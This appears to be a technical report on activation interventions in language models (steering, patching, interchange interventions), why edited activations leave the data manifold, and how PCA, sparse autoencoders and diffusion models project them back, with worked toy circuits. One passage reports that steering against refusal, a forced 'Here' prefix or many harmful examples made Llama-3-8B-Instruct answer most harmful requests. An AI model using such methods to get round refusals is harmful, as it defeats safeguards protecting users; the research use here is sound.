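# Projecting Activation Interventions onto the Data Manifold with Learned Generative Models

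## Why edited activations fall outside what a network normally produces

An activation intervention changes a neural network's internal state while the network processes an input. Researchers use these interventions to find out what internal states encode and to control what a language model writes without retraining it. But the edited state is often one that no ordinary input would produce, and the later layers, which were trained on ordinary states, must then process it. Some methods train a second model on a large sample of ordinary states and use it to move the edited state closer to them before the network continues. The main open question about these methods is how much of the edit survives this correction and what else the correction changes.

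### Editing a network while it runs

A neural network computes in layers, and the vector of numbers it computes at one layer is called an activation. A language model usually has one activation per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 entries. Below, h denotes the activation at one layer and one token.

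Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The direction is often the difference between two average activations. For example, subtracting the average over neutral texts from the average over sad texts gives a vector that points roughly from neutral towards sad. Adding enough of this vector makes the model continue a neutral prompt in a gloomy tone.

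Activation patching replaces an activation instead of shifting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual version, in which researchers run the network on one input x̃ and store its activations, then run it on another input x and overwrite some activations with the stored ones.

h′ = h(x̃)

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) writes activation patching in the notation of causal inference as f(x | do(h(x) = h(x̃))), the output on x when the experimenter forces activation h to the value it took on x̃. Suppose x is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and x̃ is the same sentence about the Colosseum. If overwriting one activation at the last token of the landmark's name changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carried information about the location. Experimenters also overwrite activations with zeros, averages or random noise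 instead of values from another input.

An interchange intervention is a patch with a hypothesis behind it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives an example with sums. A simple program adds three numbers by first computing S1, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. On [1, 3, 5] it has S1 = 4 and returns 9; on [4, 5, 6] it has S1 = 9 and returns 15. Put the second S1 into the first run and the program must return 9 + 5 = 14. Someone who suspects that a neural network keeps S1 in some part of its activation can swap that part alone between the same two inputs and see whether the network also answers 14. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

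h′ = W⁻¹ [ (I − D) W h_target + D W h_source ]

where W is an invertible matrix that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, D is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates thought to hold the variable, and I is the identity. The selected coordinates come from the source run and all the others stay as they were in the target run. Usage is loose in this field, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The narrower sense is the more useful one for asking what an edit changed by accident, because it states in advance what the edit should leave alone.

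### Edit, project, continue

The corrections all follow the same three steps. The first computes h as usual and edits it into h′ using any of the formulas above. The second projects h′ through a map P, usually one learned from the activations of ordinary inputs, to get h* = P(h′). The third runs the remaining layers with h* in place of h.

The aim is for h* to lie on or near the data manifold, the region of activation space that ordinary inputs reach. In geometry, projecting onto a set means finding the nearest point in it. Most of the learned maps don't do this, so "projection" here covers any map that replaces an edited activation with a more typical one. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a study of steering, uses a very crude version that requires no learning. It rescales each steered activation to the length it had before steering, h* = h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖. The result has a typical length but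 may still point in a direction that no ordinary activation takes. An autoencoder, a diffusion model or a conditional generator can in principle correct the direction too, but this risks undoing the edit, which was itself a change of direction.

### How an edit leaves the natural range

Steering is the easiest case to explain because it moves an activation along a straight line. Ordinary activations fill a bounded region, so a large enough move must leave it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds on this picture by assuming that an activation's "validity", meaning how reliably the later layers can decode it, declines as steering moves it away from the manifold. This assumption was chosen to fit the observed loss of capability.

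The edits are also large. Luo and colleagues, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), observe that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer, to have an effect. If a vector of equal length is perpendicular to h, the sum is √2 times as long as h and points 45 degrees away from it. In tests on toxicity, fear and sadness, *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that the steering effect rose with α and then levelled off, while repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model) rose sharply past a certain strength. The paper attributes this to activations leaving the manifold. That is plausible, but worse text alone can't establish it, because a very strong push towards one emotion could make writing repetitive by itself.

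Patching looks safer, because every number in a patched activation is one the network really produced. The combination of numbers may still be new. Grant and colleagues show this with two coordinates. Let the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r. Take as source the boundary point that lies r to the right of the centre, at (r, 0), and as target the one that lies r above it, at (0, r). A patch that keeps the source's first coordinate and the target's second gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

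√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 41% further out than any natural point. Those two points are the worst case. If both points come uniformly at random from the disc, the chance of landing outside works out at ½ − 4/π², a little under one in ten.

A theorem in the paper's appendix generalises the example. A region is patch-closed if every coordinate patch between two of its points stays inside it. Grant and colleagues prove that a region is patch-closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. For each coordinate, they choose a value that occurs in some natural activation. They start from an activation with the first value, patch in the second coordinate from an activation that has the second value, and continue through the last coordinate. If no patch leaves the region, the resulting combination lies inside it. The only convex patch-closed regions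 are therefore boxes whose sides line up with the axes, so a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box always has some pair of points whose patch falls outside.

Patching is therefore certain to keep activations inside the region only if the range of each coordinate is independent of the others, which is not the case when coordinates are correlated. Interchange interventions change coordinates with W, but the same requirement then applies to the new axes. The theorem does not establish how often patches leave the region or how far they go, so both have to be measured.

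### Measuring the divergence

Researchers suspected that off-manifold edits were a problem before they had measured them directly. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda reported what they called tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting inputs or activations make models behave abnormally. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warned that breaking a behaviour by taking the model off-distribution reveals little about the circuit responsible. Grant and colleagues then directly compared edited and natural activations for three common methods.

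| Method | What it does to h | Where | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, distance averaged over all layers | 100 contexts at 4 token positions, for each layer |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction | Encodes h into a small number of active features and decodes it again | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations |
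| Boundless Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) | Interchange intervention in learned coordinates | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters | 1,000 activations |

Mean-difference patching has the same formula as steering with α = 1. The experiment used it to swap the attributes of two entities in a text, then compared the resulting activations with those from texts where the swapped pairing occurs naturally. DAS trains the matrix W until swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts, while keeping the network's weights frozen. Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap.

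The distance measure was the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). Treat the natural activations as heaps of earth and the edited ones as holes of the same total size. The EMD is the least work, amount moved times distance, that fills the holes:

EMD = min over γ of Σ γᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − h′ⱼ‖

with γᵢⱼ the amount that goes from heap i to hole j. Two finite samples never coincide, even when both are natural, so the authors also measured the EMD between one natural sample and a second, separately drawn one, and subtracted it:

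divergence = EMD(natural, edited) − EMD(natural, natural again)

For all three methods, the edited activations lay further from the natural sample than that baseline. Grant and colleagues plot the distances without printing their values, so the methods can't be ranked by exact figures. They add that this finding doesn't show that any of the methods, or the claims made with them, are wrong.

The SAE result is awkward for the proposed remedies, because autoencoders are among the tools researchers propose for pulling edited activations back toward the natural distribution. In the SAE condition, the autoencoder only reconstructs unedited activations, yet its reconstructions already differ measurably in distribution from natural ones.

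However, the EMD compares whole distributions, so a positive value does not show that any single activation is off the manifold. If the edited activations all clustered in one small part of the natural region where activations are common, the distance would be positive even though every one of them was a possible state. Grant and colleagues therefore add several other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations.

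Some edits do stay close to what the network normally produces. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked three kinds of intervention on Google's Gemma 3. The edited activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Pairs of natural activations from different trials typically had cosines of 0.997 or more and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The right-angled steering above, with a cosine of 0.71, is a much larger change by that standard. The study also has a control that depends less on geometry. Patching at one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position, with almost the same drift, restored none. General disruption is unlikely to be so selective. The geometric check is weaker than it looks, though, because a cosine of 0.997 between unrelated natural activations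 means that most of each vector is a component they all share. An edit could scramble much of what distinguishes them and still score above 0.99.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An activation can leave the natural region without affecting later computation. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix M, any shift v with Mv = 0 has no effect, because M(h + v) = Mh. For instance, if M has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), the shift (1, 1) changes neither output. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to ψ, the whole computation after the edit. A shift v is in the behavioural null-space for a set X of activations if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a quantity, raising it from 1 to 15 does not change the result. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless.

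The pernicious sort works through a hidden pathway, a unit or circuit that is silent on natural activations and becomes active after an edit, or else changes behaviour in contexts that the experimenter did not test. A related example from their appendix shows how such an edit can mislead. A layer classifies by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and on all natural inputs h₁ equals h₂, so these two cancel and the other two decide. The target is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patch only the second coordinate and the target becomes (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1. The class flips, just as it should if h₂ encoded the class, yet h₂ has no net influence on any natural input. Grant and colleagues concede that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. They get a similar false confirmation without it, in a small circuit where adding a mean difference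 switches on a unit that is silent for both natural classes.

Behaviour that changes only in other contexts is harder to detect. In an extension of that circuit, the edit produces class A, as intended, while a separate context input is below 0.75. Above that value, it produces a third class, C, which natural activations never produce while the context input is below 1. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss this change, and testing every context is impossible.

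Whether a divergence is harmless therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim to have found "a" pathway that does something from the claim to have found "the" pathway. A hidden pathway that yields the right answer invalidates only the second claim. The claim's level of detail also matters. The shift (1, 1) above doesn't change the outputs of M but changes every individual product inside the multiplication, so it is harmless to a claim about the layer but undermines one about single weights. A developer who steers a chatbot makes no claim about mechanism and can tolerate hidden pathways unless one changes the chatbot's behaviour in a conversation nobody tested.

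This makes an automatic test difficult, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score other models' answers), includes one. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance (distance in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations) exceeds 2. It classes a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is under 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and as pernicious otherwise. The distance threshold is too low for components with many dimensions, unless the library first rescales for dimension. A typical draw from a Gaussian in d dimensions lies about √d from the mean, so natural activations in a 100-dimensional component would score around 10. The size of the effect is also a poor sign of harm, because a successful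 edit should have a large effect, while a dormant change has a small one until the context shifts.

Even so, there is some evidence that distance matters. In one regression over 30 alignments that Grant and colleagues trained on synthetic data, the EMD along the causal axes accounted for about 73% of the variation in interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that gave the predicted output. Alignments with a larger EMD tended to have lower accuracy. However, a third of the alignments were trained only on the Counterfactual Latent loss, which rewards closeness to natural activations, so the training method varied along with the distance.

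### What a projection has to achieve

To repair an edit, a projection has to meet three requirements. The result, h*, should be typical, meaning that the network could have produced it on some ordinary input. Whatever the experimenter set to a new value should still have that value in h*. And the projection should not change anything the edit was meant to leave alone.

Any two of these are easy to meet together. Doing nothing preserves the edit and changes nothing else, but leaves the activation as atypical as before. Returning the original h gives a typical activation and leaves everything else intact, but deletes the edit. Substituting a natural activation that has the edited value gives a typical result and keeps the edit, but replaces the rest of the sentence's content with another sentence's. Sometimes all three cannot hold at once, because the new value never occurs with the rest of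 the original content in any natural activation. A projection then has to give up part of the edit or part of that content.

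## What it means to project an activation onto the data manifold

What a projection loses depends on what the map P computes. Researchers use "projection" for at least four different computations, applied with three different sets of activations as targets. In a circuit small enough to check by hand, some combinations of computation and target set keep an edit and others delete it.

### Four operations with one name

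The theory comes mostly from image restoration, and it starts from an assumption about noise. Suppose that h′ is a natural activation x plus random Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in each coordinate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each natural activation was the starting point:

p(x | h′) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖h′ − x‖² / 2σ²)

Here p(x) is how often x occurs on ordinary inputs. The posterior, p(x | h′), is highest for activations that are both common and close to h′.

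The simplest projection returns the nearest natural point, the x with the smallest distance ‖h′ − x‖. *Fast, Accurate Manifold Denoising by Tunneling Riemannian Optimization* (2025) interprets this point as the maximum-likelihood estimate of the clean signal when all points on the manifold are equally common. If some points are more common than others, the counterpart is the most probable point, the x with the largest p(x | h′), which balances closeness to h′ against how common x is.

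A different projection returns the posterior mean, the average of all natural activations weighted by their posterior probability:

h* = Σ x · p(x | h′)

The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, so a denoiser trained to minimise squared error learns to approximate it. A posterior draw instead picks a single natural activation x at random, with probability p(x | h′). A conditional draw does the same, but only among natural activations that have the value the edit was meant to set, such as those in the intended class.

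The posterior mean can be a value that the signal never takes. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, illustrate this well-known defect with a signal that is always −1, 0 or 1, observed through noise of variance 1. The posterior mean can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it is almost never one of the signal's three values. If those values are equally common, an observation of 0.5 gives a mean of about 0.27. In images, this averaging causes blur.

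Choosing the most probable point avoids the averaging but causes a different distortion. In the same example, if −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, the most probable value is never 0, even though 0 does occur. Blau and Michaeli also tried both estimates on noisy pictures made from 54,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,400 blank ones. The posterior mean was blurred, while the most probable image was blank more often as the noise grew. Blanks make up one in eleven of the images, but they are all identical, so the blank image is 5,400 times as common as any particular digit image. Projection could similarly move an edited activation to one that occurs unusually often.

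The most probable point can also jump when the observation changes only slightly. *Learning from small data sets* (2023) gives the example of a signal clustered around −1 and 1. When the observation moves from just below zero to just above it, the most probable value switches from one cluster to the other, while the posterior mean stays near zero, far from both. Projecting to the most probable point could therefore send two almost identical edits to quite different natural activations.

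A posterior draw avoids both blurring and bias towards the most common point. *Stochastic Image Denoising by Sampling from the Posterior Distribution* (2021) uses draws to restore images for this reason, producing several different plausible images from one noisy input. However, a draw's expected squared error is exactly twice that of the posterior mean, because the draw and the true signal vary independently around the same mean.

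All of this assumes that h′ is a natural activation plus noise, which is untrue of an edited activation. Its displacement includes both the edit and damage, and p(x | h′) does not distinguish the two. The first three operations can keep the edit only if enough of the natural activations near h′ have the new value. The conditional draw avoids this dependence on nearby activations by specifying the new value in advance, but it requires a generator that can be conditioned on that value.

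*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* describes its diffusion method, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), as projecting a steered activation back onto the learned manifold while preserving its meaning. In the paper's pseudocode, GLP mixes the steered activation with random noise, then removes the noise in steps. Of the four operations, this is closest to a posterior draw. GLP is also unconditional, so it receives no information about which concept the steering was meant to add.

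### When the operations agree

Much of the literature treats denoising and nearest-point projection as the same thing, which is nearly right for small disturbances. *Denoising* (2024) gives the usual geometric reason. If images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, noise pushes them off it at right angles, and removing a small amount of noise amounts to projecting them onto the surface's local tangent.

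How small the disturbance must be depends on the manifold's reach. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) defines the reach as the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has exactly one nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The paper shows that denoising approximates projection when the noise is small compared with the reach. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) proves a similar approximation inside a tube around the manifold, and needs a separate assumption to keep its optimisation steps inside the tube.

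That assumption is doubtful for activation edits. A steering vector whose norm equals the activation's may well move the activation beyond the manifold's reach, where the nearest point on the manifold may not be unique and the posterior mean may be far from any nearest point.

### Three things to aim at

Grant and colleagues define divergence using the support of a class K, which is roughly the set of activations that inputs of class K produce. They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the support of the class it was edited towards. A natural class-B activation is therefore divergent if the edit was supposed to produce class A. Since researchers have only a finite sample of the support, the nearest point they can find is an activation they have recorded.

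The convex hull of the support is a larger set that contains every weighted average of natural activations, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Finding the nearest point on a curved manifold is a hard optimisation problem that may have several solutions, but a closed convex set always has exactly one nearest point. *Denoising data using convex relaxations* (2026) projects onto the manifold's convex hull instead of the manifold itself to avoid the hard optimisation. However, the hull fills in every gap in the support. The hull of a circle, for example, is the whole disc, including the centre, which is further from the circle than any other point in the disc.

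Methods that use generative models usually define the target of the projection by a learned density. A model trained on a sample of activations assigns a density to each point in activation space, and the projection moves h′ towards regions where that density is high. These regions have no sharp boundary, and their extent depends on how much the model smooths between its training activations.

### The same edit under each projection

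The circuit in which Grant and colleagues find a hidden pathway is small enough to try all of this on. Its input is an activation with four coordinates, which feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. There are four natural activations, two in each class.

| Name | Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
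|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The class averages are [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for B, so the mean difference from B to A is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding it to B1 gives

h′ = [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5]

with a score of 0.5. The edit appears to have worked, but the whole score comes from u₃, which is silent on all four natural activations.

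Grant and colleagues then project h′ onto the convex hull of class A, which is the line segment between A1 and A2. The nearest point on it is the midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. All three units are inactive there, so the score is 0 and the projection has undone the edit.

The first two rows below restate those results. The other rows, and all later numbers for this circuit, were computed for this report from the published weights. The posterior uses equal prior probabilities for the four natural activations and a noise variance of 0.25.

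| Projection | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0.5, class A |
| Nearest point in the class-A hull | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0, class B |
| Nearest class-A activation | A1 or A2 (a tie) | 0.25 or 0.5, class A |
| Nearest of all four activations | A1, A2 or B1 (a tie) | 0.25, 0.5 or 0, undecided |
| Posterior mean over all four | [0.331, 0.331, 1, 0.006] | 0, class B |
| Posterior draw over all four | A1, A2 or B1, each 33.1%; B2, 0.6% | class A in 66% of draws |
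| Draw conditioned on class A | A1 or A2, each 50% | 0.25 or 0.5, class A |

The ties arise because h′ has the same squared distance, 0.75, from A1, A2 and B1 (its squared distance from B2 is 2.75). The reach of this set of four points is 0.5, half the smallest distance between any two of them. Since h′ is about 0.87 from its nearest neighbours, it lies outside the region where the operations should agree.

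The tie between the classes also depends on the strength of the edit. If the experimenter adds α times the mean difference to B1, the squared distance to A1 or A2 exceeds the squared distance to B1 by 1 − α. When α < 1, the nearest natural activation is B1, so projection removes the edit completely. When α > 1, the nearest is A1 or A2 and the edit succeeds, so the projected result changes abruptly at α = 1 rather than gradually as α increases.

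The posterior mean fails at every strength. It gives class A a probability of 66% in the table, yet its result belongs to class B. Write b₁ and b₂ for the posterior probabilities of B1 and B2. A1 and A2 are always equally far from the edited activation, so they share the remaining probability equally, and the sums inside the three units come to

−b₁/2,  −(b₁ + b₂)/2  and  −b₁ − 2b₂

None of these can be positive, whatever the edit strength or noise variance. Conditioning on class A doesn't help if the projection still takes the mean, because with b₁ = b₂ = 0 the result is again the midpoint and the score is 0. In this circuit, the edit works when the projection returns a single natural activation instead of an average.

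### What the hull result establishes

Grant and colleagues take the edit's failure after hull projection as confirmation that its original effect came from divergence "rather than a within-manifold causal mechanism". This is partly right, because the projection changed only one coordinate, h₄, from −0.5 to 0. The edit's success therefore depended on a negative h₄, which no natural activation has.

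But the midpoint is not a natural class-A activation either. It is divergent by the paper's definition, since the support of class A contains only A1 and A2. A point on the segment has the form [a, 1 − a, 1, 0], and its score is 0.5a − 0.25 when a is above one half and 0.5 − a when it is below. The midpoint is the only point in the hull of class A that the network does not assign to class A. The network detects class A from a high h₁ or a high h₂, and averaging the two cases leaves neither high.

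A1 differs from B1 only in the coordinate h₁, and it reaches class A through u₁, a unit that fires naturally. So the failure doesn't show that moving B1 into class A requires a hidden pathway.

In the paper's other case, adding the mean difference to B2 gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5], with a score of 0.25. This time the hidden unit stays inactive and the score comes from u₁. Hull projection still sends this activation to the same midpoint and undoes the edit. An experimenter who took the loss of an effect under hull projection as the sign of a hidden pathway would be wrong here, although no natural activation has an h₄ value of 0.5.

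It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Averaging is harmful here because class A consists of two separate points with no natural activations between them. If ordinary inputs produced activations all along the segment between those points, the midpoint would be natural, and a trained network would presumably classify it correctly. The circuit also encodes almost nothing besides the class, so it can't show collateral change, meaning changes to content the edit was meant to leave alone.

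### Whether any prompt could produce the result

Reachability is a stricter standard than any of these targets. An activation is reachable if some actual prompt makes the network produce it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that steered activations almost never meet this standard. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. The activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and the paper calls everything between them a hole.

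The argument builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which studies the map from discrete prompts to continuous hidden states and proves that, with probability one, two different prompts never produce the same state. Mishra and colleagues adapt the proof to steering. For one steered prompt and one candidate prompt, they define

g(Θ) = ‖natural activation − steered activation‖²

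as a function of the model's parameters Θ. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. The set of zeros of such a function has zero volume unless the function is zero everywhere. It is therefore enough to construct one setting of the parameters where g is positive. A model whose parameters came from a continuous random distribution then has no chance of an exact match, and because the prompts are finite in number, the same holds for all of them at once.

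They prove this for random steering vectors and then for the usual difference of two averages. A third theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to make the steered activation equal another prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The theorems assume that the network's activation functions are analytic, as tanh and GELU are, that its initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, and that training takes finitely many gradient steps. For the difference of averages, each of the two sets must also contain at least two prompts, some prompt in one set must differ in length from some prompt in the other, and there must be no position where all the prompts in a set have the same token. Mishra and colleagues say that practical prompt sets satisfy these conditions, but this is doubtful for the last one as written, since chat prompts normally start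 with the same marker tokens. The proof seems to use that condition only to rule out a coincidence involving the final tokens, so a weaker one would probably be enough.

The theory also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. The paper leaves rounding to future work, though its experiments gave the same outcome on a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

Those experiments used three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and ten prompts for each of two kinds of steering, against refusal and towards an "evil" persona. The SipIt algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and went on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

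When Mishra and colleagues made the algorithm accept the closest token anyway, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model's response to that prompt showed no steering. The procedure is a nearest-point projection onto activations that prompts produce, and it deleted the edit, just as B1 absorbs a weak edit in the circuit. However, the search considered only prompts of the same length, and from the second token on, only continuations of what it had already reconstructed, so it could have missed a closer activation from a quite different prompt.

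Prompts can produce much the same behaviour as steering even when they can't produce the same activations. In the same paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from answering 3.8% of harmful requests to answering 92.8% when its answer had to begin with the word "Here", compared with 99.0% under steering. Showing a model 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers could also overcome refusal, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

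### Why high density is not reachability

A learned density can't guarantee that an activation is reachable. There are only finitely many reachable activations, and a finite set of points has zero volume, so a sample from any continuous density has probability zero of being one of them. However good a diffusion model is, its output is almost surely unreachable, like the raw steered activation.

In the four-point circuit, the density can be misleading. Suppose a model has learned a density by placing a Gaussian of variance 0.25 around each natural activation. By this report's calculation, the midpoint between A1 and A2 then has 98% of the density at A1, although no input produces that midpoint. The percentage falls to 2% with a variance of 0.05 and rises to 125% with a variance of 0.5, which would make the midpoint more typical than a real class-A activation. Whether the midpoint ranks above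 or below A1 depends on the amount of smoothing, and the data don't determine the right amount.

However, exact reachability is too strict to be a useful goal. Adding a vector of length one billionth to an activation would almost surely make it unreachable without changing anything the network does. In practice, h* only needs to be close enough to a reachable activation for the later layers to process it in the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether it is that close.

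Projecting each token's activation separately can produce a combination of activations that the model could never reach, even if each projection returns a recorded activation. If different prompts never share a state, the activation at one token determines the entire text up to that point. Activations at neighbouring tokens are then compatible only if they come from the same text, and projecting each one separately does not enforce this. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains its model on single-token activations, so the density it learns contains no information about which activations can occur together at neighbouring tokens.

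## Correcting edits with autoencoders and fitted surfaces

The simplest learned projections don't estimate how common each activation is. They learn a restricted way of describing natural activations and discard whatever part of an edited activation doesn't fit the description. An autoencoder does this with two maps. The encoder, Enc, turns an activation into a code z, and the decoder, Dec, turns the code back into an activation. Training on natural activations makes Dec(Enc(h)) close to h. To correct an edit, researchers run the edited activation through both maps:

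h* = Dec(Enc(h′))

An autoencoder removes whatever its code can't represent, which can include original content as well as the edit. If the code can represent the edit, the autoencoder keeps it, even when the result is atypical.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear version. It finds the directions in which natural activations vary most and keeps the first few. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, and μ as the average natural activation,

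z = Uᵀ(h′ − μ)  and  h* = μ + Uz

This returns the point nearest to h′ in the flat subspace that the kept directions span around μ.

In an example with two coordinates, the one kept direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the average activation is zero. The activation h = (4, 3) lies on the line along that direction. An edit adds 2 to the first coordinate, so h′ = (6, 3). The code is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6, and decoding gives h* = (5.28, 3.96). The first coordinate has risen by 1.28 instead of 2, so the retained share, the fraction of the original displacement that remains, is 64%. The second coordinate has risen by 0.96, although the edit did not change it. The correction would remove any edit at right angles to the line, along (−0.6, 0.8), whatever its strength.

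The retained share stays at 64% however strong the edit is, so PCA can't correct an edit that is too large. Adding 200 instead of 2 gives h* = (132, 99), which is 165 from the origin, compared with 5 for h. That point is on the kept line but far from any natural activation.

PCA can also leave an edit uncorrected. In the four-point circuit of Grant and colleagues, every natural activation has h₃ = 1, and the other three coordinates vary in three independent directions. PCA with three components therefore returns the mean-difference edit unchanged, including the negative h₄ that switches on the hidden unit.

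### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much longer than the activation, but only a few of its entries are non-zero at a time. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest results. Each remaining entry zᵢ is the strength of one feature, which has its own direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds these up:

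Dec(z) = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the squared distance between h and Dec(z), usually with a penalty on the sum of the zᵢ to keep the code sparse. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features activate. The reconstruction error, ε = h − Dec(z), is whatever the features fail to capture.

Researchers can use an SAE on an edit in two ways that look alike but preserve different things. One is to reconstruct the edited activation, as above. The other is to encode the original activation, change one or more features so that z becomes z′, and add the original error back:

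h* = Dec(z′) + ε = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Reconstruction discards everything the SAE can't represent, even when the edit is zero. Adding the error back preserves that content, and with no edit it returns h exactly. If the experimenter raises a single feature i by δ, the formula becomes h* = h + δdᵢ, which is ordinary steering along dᵢ with strength δ. This keeps both the edit and the original content because it never projects anything. The SAE supplies the direction and indicates how strongly the feature fires on ordinary text, but it doesn't correct the edited activation.

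For example, suppose a toy SAE has two features, one for each of the first two coordinates of the activation. Each feature equals its coordinate when that coordinate is at least 1, and is zero otherwise. For h = (3, 0.4, 0.5), the code is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 0.4, 0.5).

| Operation | Before reconstruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct with no edit | (3, 0.4, 0.5) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Add 0.5 to the second coordinate, reconstruct | (3, 0.9, 0.5) | (3, 0, 0) |
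| Add 1 to the second coordinate, reconstruct | (3, 1.4, 0.5) | (3, 1.4, 0) |
| Set the second feature to 1, add the error back | none | (3, 1.4, 0.5) |

The SAE removes the weaker edit because it stays under the feature's threshold, but leaves the stronger one unchanged. Unlike PCA, an SAE can therefore remove different fractions of two edits in the same direction, depending on their size. The last row also shows that a feature set to one value can have a different value when the result is encoded again. Encoding (3, 1.4, 0.5) gives 1.4 for the second feature, although it was set to 1, because the error already contained 0.4 of it.

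### Why the output need not be typical

A decoder accepts any code, including combinations of features that no natural activation produces. Training only uses the codes of natural activations, so it doesn't constrain the decoder's output for other codes. The decoder also doesn't limit the size of its output, because doubling every feature value zᵢ doubles the sum Σ zᵢdᵢ.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct natural activations perfectly even if its individual features don't point in natural directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the case where every natural activation is a multiple of one unit vector, q. Let r be a unit vector perpendicular to q, and let two features have the directions 0.5q + 0.87r and 0.5q − 0.87r. For any positive multiple of q, both features fire equally and their r parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact (two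 mirrored features handle negative multiples). Other angles also work, so infinitely many SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with different features. Raising only one feature by 1 moves the activation 0.87 away from the line of natural activations. Reconstructing the edited activation would remove that sideways movement and keep the 0.5 along q.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) looked for a similar gap in a real model. Activations that GPT-2 produces are usually surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes barely affect the output. Artificial activations built from SAE features were more similar to real ones when they respected statistical and geometric properties of the features, but they still lacked these plateaus. So a decoder's output may contain plausible features and still affect later layers unusually. This fits Grant and colleagues'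 earlier finding that SAE reconstructions of unedited activations differ in distribution from the originals.

### What reconstruction errors do to predictions

In 2024 Gurnee measured how much these errors affect the next-token predictions of GPT-2 small. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites this work for the finding that SAE errors are "pathological". Gurnee replaced the residual-stream activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions, across 2 million tokens of text, and repeated this for each layer. As a control, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. Gurnee compared the two replacements using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities moved from their original values.

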